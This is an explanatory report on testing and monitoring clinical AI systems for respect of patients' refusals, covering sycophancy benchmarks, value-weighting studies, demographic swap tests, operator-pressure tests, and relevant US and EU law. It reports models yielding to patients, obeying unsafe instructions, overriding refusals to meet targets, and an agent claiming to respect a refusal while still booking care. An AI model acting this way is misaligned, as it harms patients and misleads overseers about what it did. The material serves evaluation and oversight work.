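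One Claude model never gave in to the patients in a test by Peng and colleagues, while a later one often gave in to the caregivers in a test by Mishra and colleagues. The tests differ, so these results do not show that the newer model is weaker. Peng and colleagues put the relevant guideline in the model's instructions, whereas Mishra and colleagues gave the model only the patient's details and the conversation. Supplying the guideline may help a model hold its position, although many models in Peng's test gave in despite having it.

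### Training for both at once

Training against these benchmarks alone could produce a model that resists everything a patient says, including a refusal. Suppose a man with chest pain says it is only indigestion and he is not going to hospital. MedPRESS rightly counts agreeing that it is indigestion as a failure, but a model could score well by repeating its advice for as long as he keeps talking. The model has to separate his belief, which may be false, from his decision, which he may be entitled to make. It should say that this could be a heart attack and that he needs an ambulance now, and alert a clinician who can check that he understands. It should not pretend to agree with him or tell him that he has no choice.

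| Situation | Wanted behaviour | Faults to train against |
|---|---|---|
| An informed patient refuses treatment | Record the refusal, stop offering the treatment and say what care continues | Asking again without a new medical reason |
| A patient refuses because of a false belief | Correct the belief once and clearly, then accept the answer | Agreeing with the belief, or piling up arguments |
| A patient demands a harmful treatment | Decline, give the reason and offer a safer option | Giving in because the patient persists |
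| A caregiver wants something for the patient | Ask what the patient wants or would have wanted, and help with the caregiver's own difficulties | Treating the caregiver's wish as the patient's |

Developers can teach a model the difference between respecting a refusal and giving in to a demand by using pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one, a woman says five times, with growing anger, that she does not want antibiotics for a kidney infection. In the other, she says five times that she does want them, for a cold. The model should accept her refusal but not her demand, so it will fail one of the conversations if it has only learned to yield or only learned to stand firm. Similar pairs can change who is speaking. A father turns down a feeding tube in one conversation, and his son turns it down for him in the other. The model should accept the father's answer, but it should ask the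 son what his father would have wanted.

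## Testing before deployment: stated wishes, demographic swaps and operator pressure

Hospitals that buy a clinical AI system usually cannot see how the developer trained it, but they can run test cases and check its recommendations. Four tests cover most of the ways a system can put its own priorities, or its operator's, ahead of the patient's decision.

| Test | What the tester does | What the tester measures | How a system fails |
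|---|---|---|---|
| Default values | Gives it cases with two defensible options | Which values its choices favour | It chooses very differently from the clinicians and patients it will serve |
| Stated wishes | Adds a patient's wish to a case, then the opposite wish | How far the recommendation moves, and in which direction | It mentions the wish but recommends the same thing |
| Demographic swap | Changes only who the patient is | How often the recommendation changes | Patients with the same illness get different advice |
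| Operator pressure | Adds an instruction to improve a target, with and without a refusal | How often the system acts against the refusal | It overrides any clear refusal |

The hospital should set the pass marks before it sees any results. It should also test the system with the hospital's own instructions in place, because testing only the underlying model would miss their effect. The same tests work for a risk score or a learned treatment policy if the tester edits the patient's record instead of a written case, for example by adding "declined nursing home" and running the system again.

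### Default values

A system's default values are the priorities it applies when nobody has given it any. Researchers measured one such priority when they recovered cost ratios from triage decisions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) measures the weight that models give to each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Its test, VALUEPRISM, has 50 two-option dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will or discharge him. Every case includes the wishes of the patient or surrogate and a reason why the decision cannot wait. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed.

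The researchers put each dilemma to 12 models ten times and to 25 US physicians once. Each option had a label for each value: +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. For each value, Δ is the first option's label minus the second's. The researchers then found the weights w that best reproduced a model's choices in this formula, where p is the share of answers that picked the first option:

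ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

Suppose discharging the psychiatric patient promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and holding him does the reverse. Then Δ is 2 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence. If a model's weights are 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for beneficence, the right-hand side is 0.6, so the model should choose discharge about 65% of the time. A final step converts the four weights into shares that add to 100%.

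The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight, while four models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%. If the other three values shared the remaining weight equally, the formula would have the physicians side with the patient and choose discharge in the psychiatric case about 61% of the time, and the four models about 30 to 39% of the time. That difference is large, but much smaller than the weights alone suggest. The other eight models were no further from the group's overall profile than most individual physicians were.

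Models and physicians differed more in how consistent they were. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of physicians, and in a typical case they split about 18 to 7. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians. This consistency is useful because patients with the same problem get the same advice and an auditor can predict it. But a patient who wants a second opinion will rarely get one by asking the same model again. Chandak and colleagues discuss consulting several models with different priorities, though somebody would still have to choose the models and decide how to combine their answers.

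Reading a model's explanations is a poor substitute for this test. On average, the explanations mentioned 86% of the relevant values on both sides of a dilemma, even when the model nearly always chose the same side.

The results also depend on the value labels. Eight other physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, and any two of them agreed on only 59% of labels on average. They mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a value, not about whether it helped or harmed it. With the new labels, the highest-ranked value stayed the same for 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking of values stayed the same for only 2. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. A hospital can therefore use the test to find models that make unusual choices, but should not rely on a claim that a model "puts justice first".

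GPT-5.2 drafted the cases and proposed the original labels, and it was one of the 12 models tested. Physicians edited about half of the final cases and changed the labels in 36%, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The 25 physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic medical centres, and no patients took part. A hospital could give the cases to its own clinicians and patients. It could also write new cases, since developers can train on a public test.

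### Stated wishes

A system's default values matter less if it changes its advice when a patient states a preference. Basu tested this with one cancer case and one heart case, drawn from the records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Basu ran each case once without a stated preference and once with each of 12 statements, which formed six opposing pairs. One pair contrasted wanting to live as long as possible despite heavy side effects with putting quality of life first. Four models made recommendations and rated how aggressive each recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

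Whenever the patient stated any values, every model's output included a claim to have considered them. Yet the average change in the rating ranged from 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1. Eight of the 12 statements should have moved the rating in a particular direction. DeepSeek-R1's rating moved in the right direction for all eight, GPT-5.2's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's for six each, and Gemini 3 Pro's for five.

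The average change understates how responsive the models were. The other four statements were about things like how many options the patient wanted to hear about, which need not make treatment more or less aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also started at 2 on the scale, so they could drop by only one point for a patient who wanted gentler treatment. The direction of the change is a fairer measure, and Gemini 3 Pro still missed three of eight.

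Two cases are too few to show how the models compare in general. The models also rated their own recommendations, and no clinician checked whether a change from 3 to 4 meant a different treatment. Chandak and colleagues found a similarly limited response across their 50 cases. When they reversed the sentences that expressed values, three models changed their choice 23% of the time, compared with 3% when they reran the same case unchanged. Some choices should stay the same after such a reversal, so the ideal rate is below 100%.

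Basu also tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions, using only the heart case. Without these changes, the model's rating moved in the right direction for four of the eight statements and changed by an average of 0.67 points.

- Scoring each treatment against the patient's wishes raised the number of correct movements to five and the average change to 0.92 points.
- Having the model rate its own default priorities first produced the same improvement.
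- Giving the model worked examples raised the average change to 0.92 points but did not improve the direction.
- Asking what it would recommend to a patient with the opposite wishes had the same effect as the worked examples.
- Having it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average change.
- Sending the answer to a second reviewer made no difference, because the experiment never used the review to revise the answer.

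None of these differences was statistically significant. A fix that improves one model may also make another worse. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which Isaac Kohane, a Harvard physician, gave models examples of his decisions about which patients to see first. GPT-4's choices then came closer to his, while Claude's moved further away.

A hospital can improve on Basu's test by having clinicians rate the recommendations without knowing which wish the patient expressed. It should also add a version in which the patient clearly refuses the treatment, because Basu's test included only preferences. To pass, the system should adapt its recommendation to a preference where the medical evidence leaves room, but it should still tell a man with chest pain who prefers natural remedies that he needs a heart tracing. After a refusal, the plan must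 leave out the refused treatment entirely. The system's risk estimates should stay the same in every version. If the estimated chance of readmission falls because the patient wants to go home, the system is being sycophantic rather than respecting her choice.

### Labels that disclose a model's values

Basu designed the study to supply data for a proposed "Values In the Model" label, which would work like a nutrition label. The RAISE Symposium, a meeting on the responsible use of AI in health care, suggested that such labels cover two kinds of values. Allocative values concern how a system distributes resources and whose business it serves. Individual-care values concern, for example, how much risk to accept and how to weigh quality of life against length of life. The symposium concluded that nobody yet had the tests needed to fill in such a label, and that no organization had the expertise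 in AI, medicine and ethics to manage the scheme.

A label would need a separate entry for each specialty rather than one score per model, since GPT-5.2 rated its default recommendation 4 for the heart case and 3 for the cancer case. A useful label would also give the model's version, the number of test cases, how often stated wishes moved the model's advice in the right direction, and how often the model acted against a refusal. It should not rank the four principles, since VALUEPRISM's rankings changed when different physicians did the labelling.

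An operator can change a model's values with a new instruction, so a label describing those values, unlike a food label, can become inaccurate after the sale. In the growth-hormone case described earlier, GPT-4 recommended treatment when told to act as the boy's doctor and argued against it as the insurer. Whoever writes the instructions should therefore repeat the tests and issue a new label for the system patients will actually use.

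### Swap tests

A swap test shows whether a system treats patients differently because of who they are. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models with four questions about each of 500 emergency cases. Each case had a neutral version and 23 others that added a description such as Black, high-income, homeless or transgender. The version published in 2025 covered 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

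In the 2024 version, the largest differences were in recommendations for mental health assessments. Compared with the neutral version of the same cases, GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend an assessment for homeless patients and 40.6% more likely for transgender men. Qwen-2-72B was 36.4% more likely to do so for bisexual patients. One small model instead recommended fewer assessments for Arab and Asian patients. Differences in the recommended urgency of care were much smaller, at about 3%.

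The published study's best-known result is that models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times more often than clinically indicated, as TechTarget reported. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, presents the same figure as a comparison with other groups of patients, which would mean something different. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients need an assessment. A model recommends one for 50 of them when their cases don't mention sexual orientation and for 65 when the same cases describe them as gay. The 65 recommendations are 6.5 times the clinical need but 1.3 times the number made without the description. Of the 55 extra recommendations, the description caused 15, and the model would have made the other 40 anyway.

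A follow-up by Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, found a similar pattern in 136,000 answers from ten models to 100 bowel and stomach cases. Compared with patients given no description, the odds that the models recommended mental health care were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women, 1.63 times for Black homeless patients and 1.49 times for patients on low incomes. If a model referred 20% of patients with no description, odds 1.5 times as high would mean referring about 27% of the described group. The study pooled the models' answers without comparing the models, so a buyer cannot use it to choose between them.

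Some of these groups have higher rates of mental illness, but a group's average is weak evidence that a person whose symptoms match everyone else's needs an extra referral, and a clinician can ask how the patient is feeling. An unnecessary referral also stays on the record, where it may lead staff to take the patient's next refusal less seriously. A swap test cannot show which recommendation is right. If a model orders more scans for rich patients, it may be ordering too many for them or too few for everyone else, so clinicians have to judge what each case needs.

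The nine models in the first study date from 2024, and Levartovsky and colleagues ran theirs in June 2025. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 100 emergency cases of dizziness. The team used 12 models and ran every version ten times, for a total of 2.04 million answers. Repeating each version helps separate the effect of a description from random variation in a model's answers.

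A hospital can run a much smaller test by counting the cases in which the answer changes. Suppose that in 100 cases, a model recommends a mental health assessment only for the transgender version in 12 and only for the neutral version in 2. If the description made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1% of the time. But a hospital that tries 33 descriptions on four questions makes 132 comparisons, and about seven will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Levartovsky and colleagues adjusted their results for this. A hospital can also choose a few comparisons in advance and repeat any surprising result on new cases.

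Published swap tests mostly compare what models recommend, but a hospital should also compare how they respond to a refusal. The tester can write one refusal to move to a nursing home and attribute it in turn to a retired judge, a homeless man and a woman with a past diagnosis of depression. If the system accepts the judge's refusal but suggests a capacity assessment for the woman, it is treating her diagnosis as a reason to doubt a decision she explained in the same words.

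### Operator pressure

The fourth test measures whether an operator's target weakens a patient's refusal. Each case needs four versions, with and without an instruction to reduce readmissions, and with and without a clear refusal. Suppose a hospital writes 100 cases about older patients who are ready to leave, and the system recommends a nursing home this many times:

| | Patient has stated no wish | Patient has clearly refused a nursing home |
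|---|---|---|
| No target in the instructions | 40 | 1 |
| Instructed to reduce readmissions | 65 | 7 |

The instruction leads to 25 more recommendations for patients who have stated no wish, which may be acceptable if clinicians find that those patients would benefit. The seven recommendations against a refusal are failures. The instruction probably accounts for about six of them, since one also occurred without it. A hospital that tested only with both the instruction and the refusal would see the seven failures but could not tell whether to rewrite its instructions or choose another model.

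If a system can take actions, the tester should check the bookings and messages in a copy of the hospital's software as well as the reply, because a system can write "I respect your decision" and still reserve a bed. The tester should also count subtler violations, such as asking again without a new medical reason, contacting a relative without permission or questioning the patient's capacity because she refused. Some cases should involve patients who want a nursing home, because otherwise a system that never recommends one would pass. The operator's instruction should also get stronger in steps, from mentioning the readmission rate to ordering the system to secure a placement whatever the patient says, which tests whether a manager could make the system override a patient's wishes with one sentence.

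*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published result. The researchers tested 20 models on cases in which somebody asks for something unsafe. In one, the model has to decide whether to start a procedure without formal consent so that the day's list stays on time. They also took 100 real discharge plans and added a request to reduce workload by skipping part of the plan, such as arranging blood tests. Each case came with neutral wording or one of six kinds of pressure, including a direct order from a senior doctor and a promise to take the blame. Some versions also included a short safety reminder to check or escalate unsafe requests.

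Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, found that the reminder reduced harmful choices from 10.6% to 7.2% of answers to the invented cases and from 46.6% to 24.5% of answers to the discharge cases. It helped 19 of the 20 models. A hospital should include such a reminder, but a system that still skips necessary care in about a quarter of its answers to the discharge cases needs stronger safeguards.

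The pressure itself had a surprisingly small effect. Without the reminder, models made harmful choices in 9.6% of answers to the invented cases with neutral wording and 11.5% with a senior doctor's order, according to the study's supplement, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*. But the neutral versions still contained the unsafe request, so the comparison measures the effect of the order's wording, not of the request. The readmission test therefore needs a version with no instruction. Also, the request in the discharge cases conflicts with a doctor's plan, while the one in the readmission test conflicts with a patient's refusal. The high failure rate in the discharge cases is a reason to worry about instructions that serve a hospital's workload, but it does not show how often models would override patients.

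Commercial influence can change a model's recommendations even when no one instructs it to change them. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases. Adding a clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. A hospital can check for this by adding an advertisement, or a note saying which option earns the hospital more, to the same four versions.

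### What a clean result proves

A system can pass every test case that includes a refusal and still override some refusals in use. If it would override a share q of all such refusals, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 50 cases, this chance is still 5% when q is about 6%, so by the usual 95% standard a clean result doesn't rule out a true override rate of nearly 6%. For larger tests, the upper limit on that rate is approximately 3/n.

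| Cases tested, with no violations | Highest true rate compatible with the result | Overrides per 10,000 refusals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But a hospital that expects thousands of refusals a year cannot treat 50 cases without an override as proof that overrides will be rare.

Running 300 different cases gives more assurance than running 50 cases six times each. The models in VALUEPRISM usually repeated their answers, so most of the repeat runs would add little information. Minor changes of wording help little for the same reason. The tester should vary the illness, the reason for refusing, how clearly the patient expresses the refusal, and how much overriding it would help meet the target.

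The calculation also assumes that the grader spots every violation. If a grader misses half of them, finding none in 300 cases is compatible with a true rate of 2%. Clinicians should read a random sample of the conversations that passed, as well as the ones the grader flagged.

A hospital should keep two sets of test cases. The first should resemble its real patients, because only a realistic sample can give a useful estimate of how often violations occur in practice. The second should contain the hardest cases the testers can devise, such as a very sick patient whose refusal is clear but whose daughter disagrees. Violations in this set show how the system fails, and testers need far fewer cases to find them.

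Even 3,000 cases without a failure are evidence only about the version and instructions that the hospital tested. If the developer updates the model, or a manager adds a line about bed shortages to the instructions, the hospital should run both sets again before patients use the changed system.

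## Monitoring in use, appeals and legal duties

A system that passed its tests can still override patients' wishes after launch. Test cases state those wishes clearly, but staff on a busy ward may record them in the wrong place or not at all. The hospital's mix of patients may also change. The hospital therefore has to keep checking the system while it is in use.

### What to record

A hospital can find most of these problems by counting six things:

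- recommendations that contradict a documented wish
- refusals followed by the refused action
- repeat contacts after a refusal, without one of the reasons the hospital agreed in advance
- doubts about capacity and findings of incapacity, split by whether the patient had accepted or refused
- clinicians' overrides of the system, with their reasons
- appeals and complaints, with their outcomes and how long they took

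Each count needs a total for comparison, because six repeat contacts are a minor fault after 1,000 refusals but a serious failure after 10. Each entry should show which version of the model and instructions was in use, what the patient had said by then and who approved the action. The hospital should break the counts down by age, sex, race, language, disability and psychiatric diagnosis. People who are not responsible for meeting the system's target should compile the counts.

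### One month of counts

Suppose a discharge and outreach system made one recommendation for each of 1,000 patients last month, 200 of whom had a psychiatric diagnosis. The hospital set its triggers before launch.

| Measure | No psychiatric diagnosis (800) | Psychiatric diagnosis (200) | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals recorded | 120 | 40 | Down by a third in a month: phone a sample of patients |
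| Recommendations against a documented wish | 6 | 2 | Over 10% of refusals: review |
| Refused action carried out | 0 | 1 | One case: pause bookings |
| Repeat contacts without an agreed reason | 6 | 2 | Over 10% of refusals: pause messages |
| Doubts about capacity after a refusal | 3 | 6 | A gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time: pause these alerts |
| Clinician overrides | 24 | 6 | None: reread a random sample every month |
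| Appeals upheld, out of those filed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 0 | None filed by a group: check that its patients know how |

Two of these results should trigger a pause. The first is that the system made a booking that a patient had refused. One case is enough, because the software should have blocked the booking, and until someone finds out why it didn't, nobody knows how many more will get through.

The system also flagged doubts about capacity for 15% of the patients with a psychiatric diagnosis who refused, compared with 2.5% of the other patients who refused. If the nine flags had been distributed at random among the 160 patients who refused, six or more would have gone to patients with a diagnosis about 0.8% of the time. Psychiatric illness can impair capacity, so the gap does not prove that the software is unfair. The hospital should check how often the system flags patients with a diagnosis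 who accepted the recommendation. If it flags only 1% of them, refusal is probably triggering the flags.

A 1% trigger will sometimes go off by chance. A hospital that makes 20 such comparisons a month should expect two or three false alarms a year, which is tolerable if a pause does little harm. If a group has only four refusals a month, the hospital will have to combine several months of data before it can draw conclusions.

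A pause should stop only the function at fault. Here, staff would phone patients about visits, while the system kept alerting nurses when someone reported chest pain. The hospital should restart automated booking once it has found the cause and the system has passed its pre-launch tests again.

### Why a clinician's approval is a weak safeguard

Hospitals often reassure patients that a person decides. Stanford Health Care, for example, tells patients that a clinician reviews the information and makes the final decisions. How well this protects patients depends on whether clinicians notice when the system is wrong.

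Experiments suggest that clinicians often fail to catch an AI's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI, and a deliberately biased model lowered that by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which part of the X-ray the model had relied on did not significantly help. Both studies tested diagnosis, where there is a right answer. A clinician who checks a discharge recommendation also has to know what the patient wants, which the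 screen may not show.

Time pressure weakens review further. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was meant to speed up payments to doctors. Cigna's software only matched diagnoses with procedures, so a doctor's signature can become a formality even without advanced AI. Managers can also weaken review by judging staff on whether they agree with the tool, as naviHealth's case managers said theirs did.

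The override rate alone does not show whether clinicians' review works. In the month described above, clinicians overrode 30 of 1,000 recommendations. If independent clinicians reread a random sample and judge 5% of recommendations wrong, the system made about 50 errors, and at least 20 reached patients even if every override was correct. A high override rate does not prove that review works either. A 2006 paper by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of them. Many of those alerts were of little use, and clinicians who routinely dismiss such alerts may also dismiss an important one.

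The hospital can make review more useful by having clinicians record their own plan before they see the system's recommendation, at least for a sample of cases. It should show them the patient's stated wish on the same screen as the recommendation, set a caseload that leaves time to read it, and keep how often they agree with the system out of their appraisals. Even then, clinicians get tired, so their review should be the second safeguard, after software that cannot book anything a patient has refused.

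### Who can stop the system

Any clinician should be able to stop the system immediately for an individual patient, without asking a manager. The hospital also needs a named person on duty at all times, such as a patient safety officer, who can pause it for everyone. That person's pay and appraisal should not depend on the readmissions target. If the executive responsible for readmissions holds the power to pause the system, using it will count against them. The supplier should not be able to restart the system, and the contract should let the hospital switch it off without a penalty.

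The officer with this power also needs a plan for working without the software. If the hospital has dismissed the staff who used to arrange discharges, the officer will hesitate to order a pause because it could leave patients stuck on the ward.

### What patients can contribute

Patients notice problems that numerical monitoring misses, and Stanford has tried giving them a formal role in assessing AI tools. According to Stanford HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, volunteers from the hospital's existing patient partnership programme joined the panel in autumn 2024, were trained in the basics of AI and are paid for their time. For each proposed tool, the ethics team sends four of them a plain-English account of what it does, how well it performs and how it might affect patients and staff. The four discuss it on a video call, and the whole panel can then suggest changes to the team's draft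 report. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports that 14 members were recruited, while the panel's own page lists 10.

STAT News' *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption* (2026) brought the panel wider attention in May. Stanford Health Policy's summary of the story, *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*, lists alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws among the issues raised. Few developers would think to ask whether a prediction justifies waking a patient to draw blood.

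In *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026), two members of the panel and two of the academics who run it conclude that involving patients is feasible and valuable, and that it did not delay assessments. They are judging their own project, and volunteers who already help run a hospital may be more confident than most of its patients. The panel also assesses tools before launch and advises the hospital's leaders, who make the decision. Patients have a more formal role at the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, a British consortium. According to Understanding Patient Data, they sit with clinicians and scientists on the committee that oversees the consortium's proposals.

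A hospital could extend the Stanford model by showing the panel the monthly counts and a few anonymized refusals. The panel could also demand a review, and managers would have to respond within, say, two weeks. It should include people who have refused care or complained. It should not have to approve the system, because the hospital could then blame the patients on the panel when something went wrong.

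### What an appeal needs

A patient who thinks the system has got her own case wrong needs a way to challenge it, because a panel represents patients in general. Olenski (2026), in *AI is forcing healthcare to decide whose autonomy it will protect*, argues that patients need more than a human somewhere in the process. They need to know when AI is influencing an important decision, and to be able to correct what it has missed and reach someone with the authority to reconsider the decision.

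Appeals also need to be fast. A three-week appeal is useless to a woman who is due to be discharged on Friday, so her existing care should continue until someone independent has decided. If she wins because the system misread a note, the hospital should look for other patients with the same kind of note, including those who never complained.

### What the law covers in December 2026

No law specifies which outcome a hospital's or insurer's software should improve. Most of the relevant laws apply to individual decisions or to what people must be told.

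| Law | Status | What it mainly reaches |
|---|---|---|
| US civil rights rule on patient care decision tools | In force | The target and the decision, but only where they discriminate |
| Medicare Advantage rule on individual circumstances | In force since 2024 | The individual decision |
| Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorization | Running in six states | Individual denials, while its pay formula creates a new target |
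| US transparency rule for AI in health records | Revised in October 2026 | Disclosure to hospitals |
| California SB 1120 and Texas SB 815 | In force since 2025 | Insurers' individual decisions |
| California AB 3030, Texas SB 1188 and HB 149 | In force | Mainly disclosure to patients |
| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | Some manipulation, the oversight of high-risk systems, and disclosure |

### Discrimination through decision tools

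Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule extends the ban to "patient care decision support tools", as McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains. The rule applies to hospitals, doctors' practices, nursing homes and insurers, among others, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

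In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The provision on decision tools is not among the parts listed in a Federal Register (2026) notice, which confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. But federal officials will no longer enforce the rule in cases of gender identity discrimination. Some of the largest differences in swap tests were in advice to transgender patients.

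The rule also obliges organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The risk score that used cost as a stand-in for need did not include race, so an organization could have met this duty without discovering the bias. The general ban on discrimination might still have applied, but a second change has made that less certain. In July 2026 HHS (2026), the federal health department, announced that it was ending liability for unintended discriminatory effects under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. LeadingAge reports that the change took effect immediately and without public consultation. Section 1557 borrows its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so officials may now be unwilling to act against a score that is unintentionally biased. Patients could not easily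 bring such cases themselves, because the National Law Review notes that the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over unintended effects under Title VI.

### Insurers' decisions about one patient

Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about whether care is medically necessary on the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history and her doctor's recommendations. In February 2024, Medicare officials said in guidance that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home but may not end payment based on the prediction alone. A doctor or another suitable professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it.

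This rule gives a patient whose coverage ends on the predicted day something specific to challenge, but it does not stop the insurer from setting staff a target for total days across all patients.

In early December the House passed a bill that would require Medicare Advantage plans to handle approval requests through a standard electronic system, according to *House passes Riley-backed bill to speed up Medicare Advantage approvals* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Kelly applauds committee passage of bill to improve seniors’ access to care* (2026) adds that the bill would make the plans' requirements more transparent and clarify the government's power to set time limits. The Senate has yet to pass it. Faster answers would help patients, but insurers could still refuse care for the same reasons they do now.

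### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare seldom required doctors to get its approval before treating patients. In January 2026 it began requiring approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Private companies review the requests and may use AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent. A clinician must review every denial, poor quality scores reduce a company's pay, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

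The last safeguard has little effect when few patients appeal. Suppose a company earns 10% of the spending it averts and wrongly denies 100 treatments that cost $1,000 each. If nobody appeals, it earns $10,000. If 12 patients appeal, roughly the rate in Medicare Advantage, and all of them win, it keeps $8,800. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". Under that wording, a company might also be paid when a doctor gives up on a request because it has taken too long.

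Delays were common at first. In February 2026, Medicare told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three days. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters, which left patients with nothing to appeal. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start, and the Arizona contractor said the problems had not affected its clinical reviews.

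The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Lena Cohen, 2026), the group says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. Hanson points out that Medicare's letters to the companies do not establish that anyone lost care they needed.

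The best evidence of WISeR's effect comes from a study described in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). In the first six months, patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Doctors may have stopped requesting some of it, in which case it would not appear in counts of denials or appeals.

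A House committee approved a ban on funding the WISeR programme, but the Senate then voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal. The current spending law expires on 11 December 2026, and Congress could use its replacement to stop the trial.

### Laws on disclosure

The main federal disclosure rule covers software that the government certifies for use in health records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review. A rule finalized in 2023 requires developers to disclose 31 facts about how they built, tested and maintain each predictive tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Hospitals receive this "model card", but patients do not.

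ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed to remove the model cards. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule, published in October 2026, kept most of the proposal's core aims but stopped well short of the planned overhaul. A hospital should confirm which disclosures its supplier must still provide, and can require all 31 in the purchase contract regardless.

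Under California's AB 3030, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Texas's SB 1188 requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to tell patients and to review its output, and the state's HB 149 extends the disclosure requirement to AI used in health services and treatment. Under these laws, the man with heart failure would learn that software wrote to him, but the hospital would not have to tell him that it could lose money if he is readmitted.

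### State laws on who may deny care

California's SB 1120 bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must decide, and the tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Texas's SB 815 forbids companies that review care requests on insurers' behalf from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part. Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska have passed laws with a similar purpose.

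These laws leave out many patients because federal law generally prevents states from applying them to Medicare Advantage plans or to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly. They also do little about doctors who sign whatever the software suggests. Congress may narrow the laws, too. *Federal AI Legislation and Regulation* describes a Senate discussion draft from March 2026 that would limit states' power to regulate AI.

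### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to limiting how a system may pursue its target. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, and AI that exploits weaknesses due to age or disability. The ban might apply to an outreach agent that frightened a frail woman into giving up her home, but probably not to one that sent five polite messages about a nurse's visit, because those are unlikely to cause significant harm.

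The Act's stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need outside approval, emergency triage tools, systems that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for health services, and systems that set health insurance prices. Developers must assess risks to people's rights as well as their safety, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Operators must keep logs, and must suspend the system if they have reason to think it endangers people.

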